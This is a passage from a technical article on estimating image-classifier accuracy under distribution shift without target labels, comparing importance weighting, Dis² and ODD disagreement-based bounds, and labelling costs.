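The same photographs and the same archive thus give 92% or 80%, depending on an assumption that we can't test with these data. Garg and colleagues show this with two bell curves and conclude that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift. They also state that the two answers differ for every classifier, but this claim is too strong and comes from a sign error in the last step of their proof. For example, if 40 of 50 horses appeared from the side and 40 of 50 dogs from the front, both assumptions would give 80%. Their conclusion about methods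 still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the answers differ.

### Importance weights in practice

Weights for covariate shift fail when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. Almost no photograph looks like a line drawing, so $P_S(x)$ is close to zero for most sketches and the ratio of target to source probability is useless. Garg and colleagues describe replacing $x$ with a representation $h(x)$ that keeps all the information relevant to the label. The weights then exist if the representations of sketches fall in the same region as those of photographs. The owner must also assume that a given representation has the same label probabilities in both, and checking that requires labels.

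Their experiments included a simple version of importance weighting that weights the photographs by the network's confidence. After temperature scaling, its MAE was 10.20 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 6.50 on natural variants of ImageNet, compared with 3.87 and 0.80 for ATC. These results are only weak evidence against importance weighting in general, because weighting by confidence alone works only if accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same, and shifts often change it.

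Reweighting is more promising for tables of data, where each column has a meaning. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) finds the weights closest to uniform that make chosen averages of the source data equal to those of the target, which avoids estimating the density ratio. Row $i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i))$, where $\Phi$ lists the quantities to match and $\xi$ is a fitted vector. Matching the mean of each column isn't enough. A column split evenly between −1 and 1 has the same mean as one split evenly between −2 and 2, but a rule such as "above 1.5" gives different results on them. The method therefore sorts each column, and the model's predictions, into ten bins and matches the share of rows in each bin.

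Amoukou and colleagues report estimates 30 to 70% better than those of earlier methods. Their theory bounds the estimate's error by the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the disagreement between pairs of models differs between the reweighted source and the target, and good matching can bring it to zero. The second is the combined error, on both datasets, of the single model that does best on the two together, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. They accept that if the source and target labels are incompatible, no reweighting method can be expected to work.

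Label shift, where only the class frequencies change, is an easier assumption to work with. *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem in non-parametric settings* (2020) shows that with enough unlabelled target data, labelled source examples are as informative for learning a classifier as labelled target examples. An owner who knew that the archive differed only in this way would gain little by labelling it.

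### Dis²: a lower bound from a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a lower bound on the target accuracy rather than an exact answer. Their method, Dis², trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the owner's network on the photographs and to disagree with it as much as possible on the sketches.

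Let $d_S(f, h)$ and $d_T(f, h)$ be the rates at which the network $f$ and a critic $h$ disagree on source and target. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(f, h) = d_T(f, h) - d_S(f, h).$$

Now put the true labels $y^*$ in the place of the critic. Disagreeing with the true labels is the same as being wrong, so

$$\Delta(f, y^*) = (1 - a_T) - (1 - a_S) = a_S - a_T,$$

which is the generalisation gap. The owner can't compute it, but can search for a critic whose discrepancy is at least as large. If $\Delta(f, y^*) \le \Delta(f, h)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

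$$a_T \;\ge\; \hat a_S - \hat\Delta(f, h) - \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4 n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S\, n_T}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on $n_S$ held-out source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs. The last term allows for chance in those measurements.

Suppose the network classifies 95% of 1,000 held-out photographs correctly. The critic disagrees with it on 2% of those photographs and on 40% of 2,500 sketches, so the discrepancy is 38 points. With δ = 0.01, the last term is 10 points. If the assumption holds, the accuracy on the sketches is at least 95 − 38 − 10 = 47%.

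The critic is a linear classifier trained on the network's features or logits. The labels can be more complicated than any linear function, so they might produce a larger gap than every critic. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is unlikely because the critic, unlike the labels, is chosen to make the network fail. They add that if the labels were the worst possible, networks would score 0% on new data, which hardly ever happens.

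That argument rests on experience, and the bound can't be more reliable than the argument. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption and the bound are equivalent, apart from the allowance for chance. The critic and the bound are the same in the two worlds above, but a bound of 47% is correct only in the first. Dis² adds a condition that people can reason about, which ATC and the other estimators mostly lack.

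### When the assumption fails

The clearest failures come from networks trained to make source and target features look alike, as in the domain adaptation described earlier. A critic with a large discrepancy would also separate the two datasets. If photographs and sketches are equally common, guessing "photograph" when the critic and network agree and "sketch" when they disagree is right with probability $(1 + \Delta)/2$, which is 69% for a discrepancy of 38 points. Training that makes the datasets hard to separate therefore keeps every critic's discrepancy small, even if the network misclassifies the sketches.

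The extreme case is Archive C from the section on feature space, where the horses and dogs have swapped places. No critic that uses these features can agree with the classifier on the photographs and disagree with it on the archive, so the discrepancy is zero. The bound therefore stays close to the source accuracy, although the true accuracy is 0%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 vision datasets with several training methods. The table shows how often the true accuracy was at least as high as the predicted one, and the MAE in percentage points. "Aligned" networks are trained to make source and target features look alike.

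| Method | Held, ordinary networks | MAE | Held, aligned networks | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.0% | 10.91 | 3.3% | 10.91 |
| DoC | 16.7% | 10.55 | 1.7% | 10.83 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 6.65 | 13.3% | 8.54 |
| COT | 25.5% | 7.00 | 16.7% | 8.08 |
| Dis², features | 100% | 28.07 | 100% | 19.18 |
| Dis², logits | 98.9% | 14.89 | 75.0% | 9.45 |
| Dis², logits, no allowance for chance | 75.6% | 8.87 | 43.3% | 6.37 |

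An estimator that erred equally in both directions would hold as a lower bound about half the time, so the methods in the first four rows tend strongly to overestimate accuracy. ATC overestimated it on 71% of the shifts with ordinary networks. Dis² with logits almost never overestimated it, but its bound was on average 15 points too low, so a network with a true accuracy of 70% would typically get a bound of 55%. With the full features, the bound always held but was 28 points too low.

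Some of this safety comes from making lower estimates. Lowering every ATC or COT prediction by a fixed amount, chosen so that 95% of predictions would hold on the other datasets, made both methods hold on about 94% of shifts, with errors of 15.0 and 14.0 points. But when they failed, they overestimated the accuracy by 8.8 and 6.5 points on average, whereas Dis² with logits failed once, by about a tenth of a point.

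Since the assumption and the bound are nearly equivalent, target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 test inputs, they confirmed it for 56% when the critic used the features but only 26% when it used the logits, so the logit version, which gives the tighter bound, has less evidence behind it.

Finding the best critic is also hard. Training can't maximise disagreement directly, because a count of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so it minimises a substitute loss. For a target input that the network assigns to class $y$, Rosenfeld and Garg use

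$$\log\Bigl(1 + \exp\bigl(z_y - \bar z_{\text{other}}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $z_y$ is the critic's logit for that class and $\bar z_{\text{other}}$ is the average of its other logits. Suppose the critic's logit for $y$ is 1 and the other two are 3 and −5. The critic already disagrees, because 3 is the highest. But the other logits average −1, so the loss is still 2.13 and training keeps pushing where nothing is left to gain.

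Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, minimising this loss perfectly can fail to find the critic that disagrees most, even with unlimited data. The bound is then too high and may be false. Their replacement loss, $-\log(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the critic's probability for class $y$, doesn't have this flaw. In the example, it is only 0.13. In a replication with 130 combinations of shift and network, the new loss found the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than δ allows when δ was small, so a better search for the critic doesn't fully fix the bound.

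### ODD: less disagreement where the data overlap

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, identify the opposite problem, that critics can be too pessimistic. If a target input closely resembles a source input, Dis² trains the critic to agree with the network on the source input and disagree with it on the target input. The critic may end up disagreeing on both, which lowers the bound unnecessarily.

Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, first trains another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. It then multiplies each target input's disagreement loss by this classifier's probability that the input is from the target. A sketch with a probability of 0.98 keeps almost all of its loss, while one that looks much like a photograph, with a probability of 0.1, keeps a tenth. The loss on the source photographs does not change.

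ODD also assumes that, within the overlap, the network's errors contribute no more to its target error rate than to its source error rate. This is reasonable where the network had plenty of photographs to learn from, provided labels follow the same rule in both datasets. The assumption would fail under concept shift, when that rule changes.

Mishra and Liu tested both methods on nearly the same image benchmarks as Rosenfeld and Garg, plus a set of online comments. For ordinary networks and critics on the logits, ODD reduced the MAE from 15.25 to 11.90 points, but it also reduced the share of shifts on which the bound held from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ = 0.01, the bound should hold on 99%. They suspect that the classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap, which makes the critic disagree too little. On shifts where only ODD's bound failed, it was too high by an average of 2.5 points.

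The gain was largest where target accuracy was high and small where it was low, probably because low-accuracy targets overlap less with the source. Line drawings have little in common with photographs, for example, so both methods would probably give nearly the same bound for a classifier trained on photographs and applied to line drawings.

Newer theory still depends on something that only labels can show. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) asks that, for every candidate model $h$ in a chosen class, the network's disagreement with $h$ on the target be at most $h$'s source error plus a small amount ε. This can be checked without target labels. It follows that

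$$1 - a_T(f) \;\le\; d_T(f, h) + e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + e_T(h) + \varepsilon,$$

where $e_S$ and $e_T$ are error rates. The network must do well if any candidate does well on both datasets. But whether one does depends on $e_T(h)$, which the owner can't measure.

### What is an estimate worth in labels?

The owner could also label ten randomly chosen sketches, which is enough to tell the two worlds apart. In the world with 90% accuracy, the network's answers have a more than 99% chance of matching at least six of the labels, and in the other world they have a more than 99% chance of matching at most four.

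With $m$ random labels, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a_T(1 - a_T)/m}$. Its distribution is roughly normal, and the average absolute error of a normal distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected absolute error is therefore

$$e \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a_T(1 - a_T)}{m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \approx \frac{2\,a_T(1 - a_T)}{\pi\, e^2}.$$

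For a true accuracy of 80% and an error of 5 points,

$$m \approx \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{3.1416 \times 0.05^2} = 40.7,$$

or about 41 labels. At a true accuracy of 50% it would take 64, and at 95% only about 12.

The same formula converts an estimator's MAE into the number of labels that would give an equally accurate estimate. The table assumes a true accuracy of 80%. The last two rows use exact probabilities, because the normal approximation is poor for such small samples.

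| Estimator and data | MAE (points) | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, natural variants of ImageNet | 0.80 | about 1,590 |
| ATC, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 3.87 | 68 |
| ATC, ordinary networks in the Dis² tests | 6.65 | 23 |
| ATC, new subtypes in Entity-30 | 10.57 | 9 |
| ATC, new subtypes in Nonliving-26 | 18.26 | 3 to 4 |
| G-ΔUQ with a frozen backbone, graphs | 24.7 | 2 to 3 |

ATC can replace more than a thousand labels on one shift and only three or four on another. The owner doesn't know in advance which kind of shift the archive has, and labelling a few dozen sketches is the most direct way to find out. Estimators have the advantage over labelling when new archives arrive every day, or when each label requires a biopsy or a specialist's time.

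Labels also make it possible to calculate a confidence interval. If 33 of 41 random sketches are correct, the measured accuracy is 80%, and a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from 66% to 90%. The interval is wide, but it is valid for any kind of shift because the owner chose the sketches at random, which makes it possible to calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole archive. This holds only if the labels are right and the owner doesn't pick the sketches that are easiest to label.

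Most of the estimators in earlier sections return a single number. The owner could compute an interval for ATC by resampling the sketches, but it would reflect only how much the estimate depends on which sketches are in the archive. With a million sketches, the interval would be very narrow, and it would be the same in both worlds. An interval could also be built from the errors on earlier shifts, but this works only if the new shift resembles them.

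Dis² does provide a bound, and it can be priced in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality, the tool behind its allowance for chance, gives a lower bound from labels alone:

$$a_T \ge \hat a_T - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If the network's answers match 33 of 41 labels and δ = 0.01, this formula gives an accuracy of at least 57%, with no assumption about critics. Dis² on the logits gives a bound that is 14.9 points too low on average. Getting a bound that close from labels takes about 104 of them by this formula, or about 60 by an exact binomial calculation when 80% of the labels match the network's answers.

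The owner needs more labels to find out how well the network does on each class. Getting the expected error down to 5 points in each of seven classes, at 80% accuracy, takes about 41 labels per class, or 287 in total. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related task, in which a classifier returns a set of possible classes that must contain the true one at a chosen rate for every class. With $K$ classes and a tolerance of ε, the number of labels grows in proportion to $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$. This result assumes a labelled sample with a fixed number of examples from each class. The owner doesn't know which sketches show giraffes until someone has labelled them, so if giraffes are rare, most of the labelling work goes into finding them.
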